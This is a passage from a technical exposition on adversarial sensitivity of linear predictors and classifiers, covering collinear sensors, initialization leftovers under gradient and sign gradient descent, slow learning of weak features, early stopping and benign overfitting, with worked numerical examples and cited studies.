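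On ordinary inputs the two large weights nearly cancel. Suppose the readings are $a=0.71$ and $b=0.70$, the true value is 1.00, and the prediction is 1.07. If an attacker raises both readings by 0.07, the first sensor's term rises by 0.55 and the second's falls by 0.45, so the prediction rises by only 0.10. If the attacker instead raises $a$ by 0.07 and lowers $b$ by 0.07, both terms rise and the prediction increases by 1.00 to 2.07, while the true value stays at 1.00.

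The attacker needs to know little about the fitted rule, because anyone who knows that the sensors normally agree can guess that the attack should make them disagree. A shift of 0.1 along the difference changes the prediction by $0.1|\hat w_2|$ whichever sensor goes up, and this change averages 0.8 over training sets. The ordinary error is typically only about a tenth, so the attack works almost as well with the wrong sign.

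### Multicollinearity

The two sensors are a case of collinearity, also called multicollinearity. Tsao (2018), in *A group-based approach to the least squares regression for handling multicollinearity*, separates the quantities that such data determine well from those they determine badly. One simulation has 12 examples and six inputs, and the inputs form two strongly correlated pairs and one nearly uncorrelated pair. Tsao kept the inputs fixed and drew label noise of variance 1 a thousand times. For a correlated pair whose true coefficients were both zero, the estimated weighted average of the two coefficients had a variance of 0.026. Half their estimated difference had a variance of 1.68, more than sixty times as much. For the nearly uncorrelated pair, the variance of half the difference was 0.083.

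Stronger correlation between two inputs makes the average of their coefficients easier to estimate. If the inputs have variance 1 and correlation $r$, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues $1+r$ and $1-r$, so the average of the coefficients has variance $\sigma^2/(2n(1+r))$ and half their difference has variance $\sigma^2/(2n(1-r))$. As $r$ goes from 0 to 1, the variance of the average falls by half and the variance of the half-difference grows without limit.

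Hoerl and Kennard made multicollinearity the main argument for ridge regression. In *Ridge Regression: Biased Estimation for Nonorthogonal Problems* (1970), they express the expected squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients as $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Those eigenvalues are $n\hat\mu_i$, so this distance is the sum of the coefficient variances above. They object that least-squares coefficients are too large in absolute value, sometimes have the wrong sign, and often make no sense given the physics or chemistry of the process. The weight of −6.36 on a sensor whose true weight is 0.71 is both too large in absolute value and wrong in sign.

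They also observe that, when inputs are strongly correlated, an analyst can change the least-squares coefficients a lot without increasing the training error much. In the two-sensor example, changing the coefficient on the difference from 10 to 0 raises the mean squared training error by 0.01, from about 0.98 to 0.99. Ridge regression accepts such a small increase in exchange for a shorter coefficient vector. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, dispute parts of the theory that followed, but the errors they list concern the ridge estimator, not the variance of least squares.

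The 1970 paper does not consider an attacker, but its formulas contain the attack terms. Multiplying the expected squared coefficient error by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the attack term when the right answer changes with the input. Hoerl and Kennard also derive the expected squared length of the estimated coefficient vector, which gives the term for a fixed answer when multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. They write that an analyst who treats the fitted rule as a black box must warn its users not to take partial derivatives, "a useless caution in practice". The partial derivatives of a linear predictor are its coefficients, which an engineer can use to decide how to adjust a process and an attacker can use to find the worst shift. Either may then move the inputs in a way not seen in the training data.

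Unstable estimates and adversarial sensitivity are different. Estimates are unstable if the coefficients change a lot when the analyst refits the rule to slightly different training data. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* notes that this instability increases with collinearity. In an adversarial attack, the fitted rule stays the same and one test input changes. Label noise causes both problems, because a coefficient that varies widely around zero is usually far from zero.

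### Inputs that break the correlation

Tsao advises against interpreting the separate coefficients of strongly correlated inputs, because such inputs rarely change separately, and recommends treating any prediction where the correlation fails as extrapolation. This works for an analyst who can choose where to predict, but it gives no protection when someone else chooses the input, unless the analyst checks each input and refuses to predict on those that don't fit the correlation.

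The correlation can also fail without an attacker. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2012), in *Collinearity*, describe a region where temperature and rainfall are correlated. Suppose only rainfall limits plant growth, but the fitted model includes temperature because the data can't separate the two. The model will then wrongly predict a change in growth under a climate scenario where temperature rises but rainfall doesn't change.

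Dormann and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 4,000 training sets of 1,000 examples each. Twenty of the 21 inputs formed four correlated clusters. They fitted 23 kinds of model and tested each on new inputs whose correlations were the same, somewhat stronger, somewhat weaker, changed in a nonlinear way, or absent. Across all the models, greater collinearity in training did not noticeably worsen predictions if the correlations stayed the same or changed slightly. If the correlations changed nonlinearly or disappeared, predictions became much worse and more variable as training collinearity increased. This was partly because some methods picked the wrong input from a cluster, and not only because coefficients were noisy. They also note that collinearity does little harm when the analyst already knows the correct form of the relationship.

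The effect can be severe for least squares on the two sensors. Suppose the readings in new data are independent, each with its usual variance of about 0.5. The difference then has a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.0001, and the standard risk averages about 50, a hundred times the variance of the true values. These random inputs cause more error than an attacker with a budget of 0.1 because they lie much further from the training pattern.

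Ordinary model comparisons can miss this sensitivity. Coefficients can vary widely when inputs are highly correlated. Yet in a simulation of such data with yes-or-no outcomes, *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* found that the choice of fitting method had little effect on predictive performance. An analyst who ranks methods by predictive performance alone would have little reason to prefer the less sensitive ones.

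### No noise, more data and real effects

Without label noise, least squares recovers the true coefficients exactly, provided that the training inputs vary along every direction. The coefficient on the sensors' difference is then zero, however small the variance of the difference, so a weak direction doesn't create false sensitivity by itself. But having no noise is a strict condition. An unmeasured influence on the label acts as noise if it is unrelated to the inputs, and rounding the label has roughly the same effect. Rounding to two decimal places gives $\sigma\approx0.003$. With 100 examples and a variance of 0.0001 along the difference, the typical coefficient error is 0.03, which is harmless, but with a variance of 0.00000001 it is about 3.

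More data reduces the effect of noise on the coefficients, but slowly. The typical coefficient on the difference is $100/\sqrt n$, so it falls from 10 with 100 examples to 1 with 10,000 and 0.1 with a million. At the two larger sample sizes, noise adds 0.01 and 0.0001 to the attack term. At 10,000 examples, noise contributes about as much as the true rule's coefficient on the sum, and with more examples most of the sensitivity comes from the true rule. The ratio of adversarial to standard risk still rises as $n$ grows, because standard risk goes to zero while the true rule's adversarial risk stays at 0.01. A high ratio at large $n$ is therefore poor evidence of a bad fit. The coefficient error depends on the product $n\mu_i$, not on $n$ alone. With a million examples and a variance of 0.00000001 along the difference, the typical error is 10 again.

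Low-variance directions are hardest for the analyst when they really affect the label. This can happen because correlated inputs need not be redundant. Dormann and colleagues describe a butterfly larva that grows faster in warm weather, both because warmth speeds its development and because its food plant grows more. Warmth and plant growth could then both belong in the model, even though they are correlated. If their true coefficients, in comparable units, are unequal, the low-variance difference between them also affects the label.

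In the thermometer example, the true coefficient on the difference is 10. With 100 examples and $\sigma=1$, the fitted coefficient has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, so its expected square is 200, half from the real effect and half from noise. The half from noise is always error. Better estimation would not remove the half from the real effect, which causes harm only if someone falsifies the readings.

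The analyst can't determine from a single fit which situation applies. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 is unremarkable whether the true coefficient is 0 or 10. Standard risk doesn't help decide whether to keep the temperature difference in the model either, because leaving it out adds $\mu_2w_2^2=0.01$ to the risk and estimating it adds $\sigma^2/n=0.01$. An experiment that deliberately varied the difference could settle the matter. If the difference had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.01, a hundred examples would determine the coefficient to within about 0.1.

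Large sensitivity can also occur without estimation error or reliance on a low-variance direction. In an example from Ribeiro and Schön, the label $y$ has variance 1, and each of $d$ inputs equals $y/\sqrt d$ plus independent noise of variance $1/d$. The predictor that gives every input a weight of $1/\sqrt d$ has a mean squared error of only $1/d$. Each input alone is only a weak guide to the label, but the predictor lies entirely along the direction of greatest variance. With 10,000 inputs, an attacker who changes every input by 0.01, less than its standard deviation, can move the prediction by 1. This large effect depends on changing all the inputs at once. The coefficient vector has length 1, so a shift of total Euclidean length 0.01 would move the prediction by at most 0.01.

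## Coefficients left over from initialization

When the training inputs vary along every direction, ordinary least squares has a single solution, whichever algorithm computes it. Analysts usually fit large models by gradient descent, which starts from initial coefficients and improves them in small steps. These steps never change the initial coefficient along a direction with no variance in the training data, and they change it slowly along a direction with little variance. What remains of the initial coefficients can make the fitted rule sensitive to shifts along these directions, even if the labels contain no noise.

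### Gradient descent along one eigenvector

At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the training error with respect to each coefficient and moves the coefficient against the slope. The step size $\eta$ sets how far it moves. For half the mean squared error (the half removes a factor of 2), the update along the $i$-th sample eigenvector is

$$\hat w_i(t+1)=\hat w_i(t)-\eta\left(\hat\mu_i\hat w_i(t)-c_i\right).$$

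If $\hat\mu_i>0$, subtracting the least-squares coefficient $c_i/\hat\mu_i$ from both sides and repeating the step $t$ times gives

$$\hat w_i(t)-\frac{c_i}{\hat\mu_i}=(1-\eta\hat\mu_i)^t\left(\hat w_i(0)-\frac{c_i}{\hat\mu_i}\right).$$

Along each eigenvector, every step multiplies the remaining distance to the least-squares coefficient by the same factor, regardless of the coefficients along the other eigenvectors. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) derive this formula in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* for training on the whole population without label noise, where the target is the true coefficient $w_i$.

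The strongest direction limits the step size. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\hat\mu_1$, the factor for that direction is below −1, and the coefficient overshoots by more at every step. The number of steps needed along a weak direction $i$ is therefore at least proportional to $\hat\mu_1/\hat\mu_i$.

In the two-sensor example with $\eta=1$, the coefficient on the sum is nearly right after a few steps. Each step multiplies the error in the coefficient on the difference by 0.9999, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps and reducing it to one per cent of its initial value takes about 46,000. The largest stable step size would only halve these numbers. The remaining error is hard to detect with ordinary test data. If the coefficient on the difference starts 5 away from its target, it is still 4.5 away after 1,000 steps, but this error adds only 0.002 to the standard risk.

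If $\hat\mu_i=0$, then $c_i$ is zero too and so is every update. The coefficient keeps its initial value however long training continues.

### The solution that gradient descent reaches

In terms of the raw inputs, the update to the whole coefficient vector is

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n\left(y_k-\hat w\cdot x_k\right)x_k .$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it always lies in their span. Computing the gradient from a few examples at a time, or averaging it over recent steps, doesn't change this. Training therefore replaces the part of the initial vector inside the span with the minimum-norm solution and keeps the part outside it, $\hat w_{\text{out}}(0)$:

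$$\hat w(\infty)=\hat w_{\text{min-norm}}+\hat w_{\text{out}}(0).$$

When the model can fit every label, gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only if it starts in the span of the training inputs, for example at zero. From any other start, it reaches the interpolator closest to that start, which is the minimum-norm interpolator plus the part of the starting vector orthogonal to the span. Because these two vectors are orthogonal, their squared lengths add, so the part left over from initialization makes the coefficient vector longer.

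Ma and colleagues compare all the rules that have zero standard risk when some directions have no variance. These rules agree on every ordinary input but differ in adversarial risk, which is $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|^2$ (half that with their loss, which has a factor of ½). The most robust rule has zero coefficients along every direction without variance. Gradient descent from a random start does not move those coefficients toward zero.

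Suppose there are $d=10{,}000$ inputs, the training data have rank 1,000, and each initial coefficient is drawn independently with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The initial vector has a squared length of about 1. Of the 10,000 dimensions, 9,000 lie outside the span of the training data, so a squared length of 0.9 remains there after training, give or take about 0.01. An attacker who knows these coefficients and has a budget of 0.1 can change the prediction by $0.1\times\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.095$ without moving the input along any direction in which the training data vary.

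How much the leftover coefficients matter depends on the size of the true coefficients. Suppose the true values have variance 1 and depend only on the 1,000 directions that the data span. If the inputs have variance 1 along each of these directions, the true coefficients have a squared length of 1, and the leftover coefficients nearly double the attack term. If the inputs have variance 100 along each, the true coefficients have a squared length of 0.01, and the attack term is 91 times that of the true rule. Ma and colleagues point out that if the starting variance stays fixed as inputs are added, the expected adversarial risk grows in proportion to $d$.

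The leftover coefficients add nothing to the standard risk if new inputs don't vary along the unseen directions either. If new inputs have a variance of 0.0001 along each of these directions, the leftover coefficients add about 0.00009 to the risk.

### Weight decay and smaller starts

Weight decay adds the ridge penalty to the training objective. With half of $\lambda\|\hat w\|^2$ added to half the mean squared error, the update becomes

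$$\hat w_i(t+1)=\left(1-\eta(\hat\mu_i+\lambda)\right)\hat w_i(t)+\eta c_i .$$

Each step now multiplies the coefficient along an unseen direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta\lambda=0.001$, the leftover squared length in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.12 after 1,000 steps and to 0.00004 after 5,000. Training converges to the ridge solution regardless of the initialization.

Weight decay also shrinks coefficients that the data support, and Ma and colleagues warn that it can bias the solution. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the bias but needs more steps to remove the leftover coefficients, and the number of steps grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

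Starting with smaller coefficients removes most of the leftover without this bias. Dividing every initial coefficient by 10 divides the leftover squared length by 100, and a linear model can start at zero. Two-layer networks have the same problem. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that the components of first-layer weights orthogonal to the data keep their initial values unless weight decay is used, which shrinks them by the same factor at each step. They describe $1/d$ as the standard starting variance and also analyse a variance of about $1/d^2$. In the linear example, a variance of $1/d^2$ would leave a squared length of 0.00009.

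The loss function also affects how much the leftover coefficients matter. A classifier's decision depends only on the sign of its output, so multiplying all its coefficients by the same positive number doesn't change the decision. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, use this to argue that leftover coefficients stop mattering at convergence. If a classifier can separate the training classes, the logistic loss keeps falling as its output grows, so the trained coefficients grow without limit while the leftover ones stay the same size. If the leftover coefficients have a squared length of 0.9, they make up 47 per cent of the total squared length when the trained coefficients have length 1, but only 0.9 per cent when the trained coefficients have length 10.

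That argument doesn't apply to squared error, which gives the trained coefficients finite targets. Even for classifiers, it may hold only after more training than anyone does in practice. Melamed and colleagues observe that the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the output grows, so training effectively stops while the output is still moderate. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialization still matters when training is finite, though they don't consider it the main cause of vulnerability.

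### Why taking signs adds new coefficients

Unlike plain gradient descent, some popular training methods change the weights along unseen directions. Adam and RMSProp give each weight its own step size by dividing its gradient by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were, so weights with small gradients still move at a useful speed. Without the running averages, only the sign of each gradient remains, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$ at each step. Ma and colleagues analyse this simpler method, sign gradient descent, to explain why image classifiers trained with Adam and RMSProp were less robust in their experiments than those trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

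In a variation on the two-sensor example, the second display always shows exactly twice the first reading, so $b=2a$, and the true value is $a$. Every training input is a multiple of $(1,2)$, and so is every gradient. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the minimum-norm solution, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Sign gradient descent from zero moves both weights by the same amount and ends near 1/3 and 1/3, because it follows the signs of the gradient, and the vector of signs is outside the span of the data. Both sets of weights give the right answer whenever $b=2a$, but the second has a component of about 0.15 along $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$, a direction in which the data never vary.

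Ma and colleagues work through a case with three raw inputs, which could be three neighbouring pixels. The eigenvectors are the average level, the slope from left to right and a zigzag:

$$v_1=\frac{(1,1,1)}{\sqrt3},\qquad v_2=\frac{(1,0,-1)}{\sqrt2},\qquad v_3=\frac{(1,-2,1)}{\sqrt6}.$$

The zigzag has the highest frequency and no variance, in imitation of natural images, whose finest detail varies little. The gradient with respect to the three raw weights is $(A+B,\;A,\;A-B)$, where

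$$A=\frac{\mu_1(\hat w_1-w_1)}{\sqrt3},\qquad B=\frac{\mu_2(\hat w_2-w_2)}{\sqrt2}.$$

While $|A|>|B|$, all three components have the same sign, and the step is along the average level only. When $|B|>|A|$, the two outer components have opposite signs. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are both positive, the signs are $(1,1,-1)$, which has a component of −0.82 along the zigzag. Each such step changes $\hat w_3$ by $0.82\eta$ in a direction that depends only on the sign of $A$.

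While $\hat w_1$ approaches its target from one side, these changes to $\hat w_3$ have the same sign and accumulate. Once $\hat w_1$ reaches the target, it oscillates around it, $A$ changes sign at every step, and further changes to $\hat w_3$ cancel. The accumulated coefficient remains because the training error doesn't depend on it.

In their numerical test, the variances are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, the true coefficients are 5, 10 and 0, and the initial ones are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02. All methods use a step size of 0.01. With exact gradients, the rules above give the following course for sign gradient descent:

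- For about 110 steps, only the coefficient on the average level changes.
- For the next 530 steps or so, all three coefficients change, and $\hat w_3$ goes from 0.02 to about −4.3.
- The coefficient on the slope reaches its target about 180 steps later.

Plain gradient descent is far slower, taking about 6,900 steps to halve the error on the average level and 27,700 to halve the error on the slope, but it leaves $\hat w_3$ at 0.02. Sign gradient descent reaches a low standard risk much sooner but ends with a longer coefficient vector. Its squared length is about 143, compared with 125 for the plain method at convergence. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.146 between the two adversarial risks, within the range of 1.04 to 1.15 that they derive. (Their printed formula has the first true coefficient in the numerator, but their derivation and the range use the second.) Adam showed the same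 pattern in their test, and its error along the zigzag grew until $\hat w_1$ began to oscillate.

The increase is only 15 per cent because the true coefficients account for most of the adversarial risk. The difference is much larger under consistent perturbations. A shift of 0.1 along the zigzag leaves the true value unchanged but moves the prediction by 0.43 after sign gradient descent and by 0.002 after plain gradient descent. For comparison, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.71.

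Which rule is more robust in this setting depends partly on the initial value of $\hat w_3$, which Ma and colleagues leave out of their comparison. Their conclusion that plain gradient descent always gives the more robust rule is therefore too strong. If $\hat w_3$ had started at 4.3, the same steps would have brought it close to zero, and plain gradient descent would have left it at 4.3. Their result also requires large initial errors and a variance along the slope of less than a third of that along the average level, and it depends on the choice of raw inputs. If the three raw inputs were the eigenvectors, the gradient along the zigzag would be exactly zero, and so would its sign.

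### Useful weak directions in classification

Slow training along a weak direction can also cause vulnerability by leaving a useful coefficient too small. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) propose this mechanism for classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They argue that some low-variance directions help to distinguish the classes, but gradient descent learns them too slowly. They offer this to explain why removing redundant input dimensions with principal component analysis hasn't made classifiers robust in practice, even though earlier theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to those dimensions.

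They illustrate this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Whether the animal has a beak distinguishes the rest. Suppose scaled wing length is spread evenly from −0.2 to 1.8 for birds and from −1.8 to 0.2 for insects, and a beak measurement is 0.1 for every bird and −0.1 for every insect. The classifier multiplies each measurement by its coefficient, adds the results, and outputs "bird" if the total is positive.

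The first gradient step from zero makes the wing coefficient eight times as large as the beak coefficient, because the average difference between the classes is much larger for wing length. The classifier gets every unshifted animal right whenever the beak coefficient is more than twice the wing coefficient, but at a beak-to-wing ratio of 2.1, a shift of 0.004 is enough to change the answer for the hardest cases. The required shift rises to 0.03 at a ratio of 3 and 0.08 at a ratio of 10, and it approaches 0.1 as the classifier comes to rely on the beak alone.

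In this example a larger weak coefficient makes the classifier more robust, unlike in the regression results, because robustness is measured differently. An attacker has to push the classifier's output past zero, so robustness depends on the size of the output divided by the length of the coefficient vector. The beak coefficient increases the length, but it also moves the output for the hardest animals away from zero.

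Haldar and colleagues prove convergence results for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In their model, the classes overlap along the strong directions but not along the weak ones. Their bound on the number of steps is proportional to the ratio of the strong variance to the weak variance for the weak coefficients, but doesn't depend on the weak variance for the strong coefficients. The loss falls quickly to roughly the lowest level that the strong coefficients can reach alone, and slowly after that. If the overlap is small, that level is close to zero, and training can look finished when the weak coefficients have hardly begun to converge, which they call an "illusion of convergence". If the classes don't overlap along the strong directions, the loss falls at the fast rate throughout.

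The theorem uses the variance within each class, which overstates the difficulty in some cases. Haldar and colleagues say that the time needed goes to infinity as the weak variance within the classes goes to zero. But their formula for the gradient includes the class averages along the weak directions, and those terms don't vanish. In the numerical example, the beak measurement has no variance within either class, yet its coefficient grows from the first step. Its total variance, including the gap between the classes, is 0.01, compared with about 0.97 for wing length, so the slowdown is a factor of about 100. The mechanism therefore requires the gap between the classes along the weak directions to be small compared with the spread of the strong features.

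If slow convergence is the cause, longer training should help, and so should a second-order method. Newton's method, for example, divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss and so takes larger steps along flat directions. Haldar and colleagues tested both remedies on convolutional networks trained without adversarial examples. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for 1,000 passes through the data. One version used Adam alone, and the other added KFAC, which approximates a second-order method with less computation.

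The training loss was near zero after about ten passes, and accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed for most of the training. Accuracy under attack kept rising, and rose much faster with KFAC. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.3, the networks trained with KFAC still classified about 80 per cent of the digits and 40 per cent of the clothing correctly. Haldar and colleagues cite an earlier result of 3.5 per cent for ordinary training on the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used Adam alone for 4,000 passes and reached about 60 per cent accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. They cite earlier results of 0 per cent for ordinary training and 47 per cent for a network trained on adversarial examples.

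These gains are surprisingly large, and the attack may have exaggerated them. The main results all use projected gradient descent, which searches for a perturbation by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. After hundreds of training passes at near-zero loss, a network's outputs can be so extreme that this gradient almost vanishes. The attack may then fail even though a damaging perturbation exists. An attack that doesn't depend on the gradient of the loss would help distinguish real robustness from a failed search.

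Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, did not improve with longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the networks converging to a different kind of solution. The lack of improvement is weak evidence against the idea that long training merely disables the attack, though normalization may also change how extreme the outputs become.

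### Stopping early or training longer

Analysts often regularize by stopping gradient descent early, before it can fit noise. Haldar and colleagues recommend training longer. Both approaches can be right, because stopping early keeps all weak coefficients near their initial values, whether their targets come from noise or from a real effect.

In the two-sensor data, suppose again that $c_2=0.001$, so the least-squares coefficient on the difference is 10. In one case the true coefficient is 0 and the 10 is an accident of the labels. In the other, the sensors are the thermometers on either side of a panel, and the true coefficient really is 10. Starting from zero with $\eta=1$, gradient descent takes the same path in both cases. The last two columns give the size of the error that a shift of 0.1 along the difference causes:

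| Steps | Coefficient on the difference | True coefficient 0 | True coefficient 10, temperatures really change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stopping after 100 steps removes almost all of the harm if the coefficient is an accident of initialization. If the coefficient reflects a real effect, stopping then leaves a predictor that barely responds to a real change in the temperature difference. Even then, early stopping reduces the errors caused by falsified thermometer readings, which are the same as those in the third column.

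Haldar and colleagues assume that the weak features separate the classes perfectly, and they prove their theorems for training on the whole population. Their weak directions therefore contain signal and no accidental patterns from a finite sample, so longer training can only help in their setting. With noisy labels and a limited number of examples, a second-order method also learns noise faster. On the two-sensor data, a single full Newton step would give the difference its coefficient of 10, whether or not that coefficient reflected a real pattern.

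For least squares, longer training along a weak direction helps when the squared true coefficient is well above the noise variance of the fitted coefficient. For the thermometers, the two are equal at 100 examples, and more examples favour training to convergence. If the true coefficient is zero and training starts from zero, any movement is error, regardless of the number of examples.

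## Fitting noisy labels exactly when there are many weak directions

The minimum-norm interpolator has no training errors, so all the label noise goes into its coefficients. Deep networks can fit a standard set of images perfectly, even with many labels corrupted, and still predict reasonably well on new ones, although textbooks used to teach that fitting noise exactly leads to bad predictions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when a linear predictor can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

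Overfitting is benign when a predictor fits noisy labels exactly but its standard risk still goes to zero as $n$ grows. For linear predictors, this requires far more weak directions than examples. The noise is spread so thinly over these directions that it barely affects predictions on ordinary test inputs, but an attacker can perturb an input along many of them at once so that the small effects add up.

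### Effective rank

The number of inputs is a poor measure of how much room there is for the noise, because a direction with almost no variance provides almost no room. Bartlett and colleagues use two effective ranks instead. They set aside the $k$ largest eigenvalues and compute from the rest

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

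Both ranks equal the number of remaining eigenvalues when those eigenvalues are all equal, and are smaller otherwise. For instance, if one remaining eigenvalue is 0.01 and the other thousand are each 0.00001, then $r_k=2$ and $R_k\approx4$, although there are 1,001 directions.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. The first $k^*$ directions are the strong ones, the rest form the tail, and the tail variance $S$ is the sum of the tail's eigenvalues. Up to constant factors, label noise then adds

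$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the standard risk. Each strong direction costs $\sigma^2/n$, exactly as in ordinary least squares. The whole tail costs $n\sigma^2/R_{k^*}$, which is small only if its effective rank is far above $n$. If $k^*$ is not small compared with $n$, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. This happens, for example, with 1,000 examples and 1,000 independent inputs of equal variance, which give the interpolator just enough room to fit the labels and none to spare.

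The fit must also avoid distorting the true coefficients, so Bartlett and colleagues require $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, to be small compared with $n$. They call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero.

These requirements conflict, because the eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave many comparable directions in the tail, but their sum must stay small. With a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, very few patterns of eigenvalues meet both. Among eigenvalues of the form $k^{-\alpha}(\ln(k+1))^{-\beta}$, only those with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$ do. Many more patterns work when the number of inputs $d$ is large but finite. For example, if the eigenvalues fall exponentially and every input then receives the same small amount of extra independent variance, fitting the noisy labels exactly is benign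 when $d$ grows faster than $n$ and the total extra variance grows more slowly than $n$ but isn't exponentially small.

### A built-in ridge penalty

Each training input has a strong part and a tail part. When the tail has a high effective rank, the tail part of every input has a squared length close to $S$, and the tail parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. If the label of example $k$ is too high by $\xi_k$, the interpolator can therefore fit the excess with a coefficient of about $\xi_k/\sqrt S$ along the direction of that example's tail part, which barely changes its predictions on the other training examples.

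The algebra starts from the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator,

$$\hat w = X^\top\left(XX^\top\right)^{-1}y .$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot products between training inputs. It is the sum of a strong part, $X_{\text{s}}X_{\text{s}}^\top$, and a tail part with entries near $S$ on the diagonal and near zero elsewhere. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all $n$ eigenvalues of the tail part lie within a constant factor of $S$. Replacing the tail part by $S$ times the identity matrix gives the strong coefficients

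$$\hat w_{\text{s}}\approx X_{\text{s}}^\top\left(X_{\text{s}}X_{\text{s}}^\top+S\,I\right)^{-1}y .$$

Ridge regression on the strong directions alone has the same formula with $n\lambda$ in place of $S$. The tail therefore acts on the strong coefficients like an implicit ridge penalty of $\lambda=S/n$. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) bounds the risks of ridge regression in this setting, and the noise part of its standard-risk bound depends on $S$ and $n\lambda$ only through their sum. An explicit penalty well below $S/n$ thus changes little.

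Ordinary ridge regression leaves training errors. Here the tail coefficients remove them. If $e_k$ is the error that the strong coefficients leave on example $k$, the coefficient on a tail direction is

$$\hat w_i\approx\frac1S\sum_{k=1}^n e_k x_{ki}.$$

### A million weak directions

Take $n=1{,}000$ examples with label noise $\sigma=1$. One direction has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. A million other directions each have variance 0.00001 and a true coefficient of zero. The total tail variance is $S=10$, both effective ranks of the tail are a million, and the built-in penalty is $S/n=0.01$.

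On the strong direction, the penalty shrinks the coefficient by one per cent and the noise gives it a standard deviation of about 0.03. On a weak direction, the formula above gives a coefficient with mean zero and variance

$$\frac{n\mu_i\sigma^2}{S^2}=\frac{1{,}000\times0.00001}{100}=0.0001,$$

so a typical weak coefficient is 0.01. With Gaussian noise, even the largest of the million is only about 0.05. Their squares add up to 100:

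| | Strong direction | All weak directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared coefficients | 1 | 100 |
| Addition to standard risk | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Addition to the attack term at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.01 | 1 |

The standard risk is about 0.002, while the true values have a variance of 1. A shift of length 0.1 raises the absolute error by about 1. If the inputs are Gaussian, the adversarial risk is 1.09, so under attack this accurate predictor does slightly worse than one that always outputs zero.

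The total is close to that of the two-sensor example, where the sensitivity came from a single coefficient of 10, but noise affects the coefficients in nearly the opposite way. In ordinary least squares, noise gives the weakest direction the largest coefficient. In the tail of a minimum-norm interpolator, a coefficient's noise variance is proportional to $\mu_i$, so weaker directions get smaller coefficients. Suppose the data had one more direction, with the same variance as the sensors' difference, 0.0001. Least squares on only the strong direction and this one would give the new direction's coefficient a typical error of 3.2. With the million-direction tail present, the typical error is 0.03, because the built-in penalty is a hundred times the direction's variance. Deleting the few worst directions would fix the two-sensor fit but not this one, because no small group of directions is much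 worse than the rest.

The attack is also harder to notice than the one on the two sensors. The worst shift moves the input by about 0.0001 along each weak direction, or 3 per cent of a standard deviation. Even a filter on the overall Mahalanobis distance would probably miss it. For Gaussian inputs, the square of that distance is typically within about 1,400 of a million, and the attack raises it by about 1,000.

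But the attacker needs to know much more than with two sensors. A shift of length 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the million-direction predictor's output by only 0.001. Knowing one training input helps a little, because a shift of the same length along its tail part changes the prediction by about 0.03 times that example's noise. To reach the full effect of 1, the attacker has to combine all thousand training inputs in proportion to their noise, or know the fitted coefficients.

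### Why the worst-case risk diverges

Hao and Zhang show that this is the general pattern of benign overfitting with noisy labels. Their theorem has four conditions as $n$ grows:

1. The part of the true values that depends on the tail vanishes: $\sum_{i>k^*}\mu_iw_i^2\to0$.
2. The built-in penalty does vanishing harm to the strong coefficients: $(S/n)^2\sum_{i\le k^*}w_i^2/\mu_i\to0$.
3. There are few strong directions and a tail of high effective rank: $k^*/n\to0$ and $n/R_{k^*}\to0$.
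4. The noise variance is well above the built-in penalty: $\sigma^2/(S/n)\to\infty$.

The first three conditions make the overfitting benign. Under all four, the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero while its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed Euclidean budget $\varepsilon>0$. As in the formula for $R_{\text{adv}}$, the correct answer stays fixed under attack. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent components with light tails, and it averages over random signs of the true coefficients. The true rule can be robust, since the conditions allow $\|w\|$ to stay bounded.

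The bound on the standard risk comes from earlier work by Tsigler and Bartlett. The bound on the adversarial risk takes three steps.

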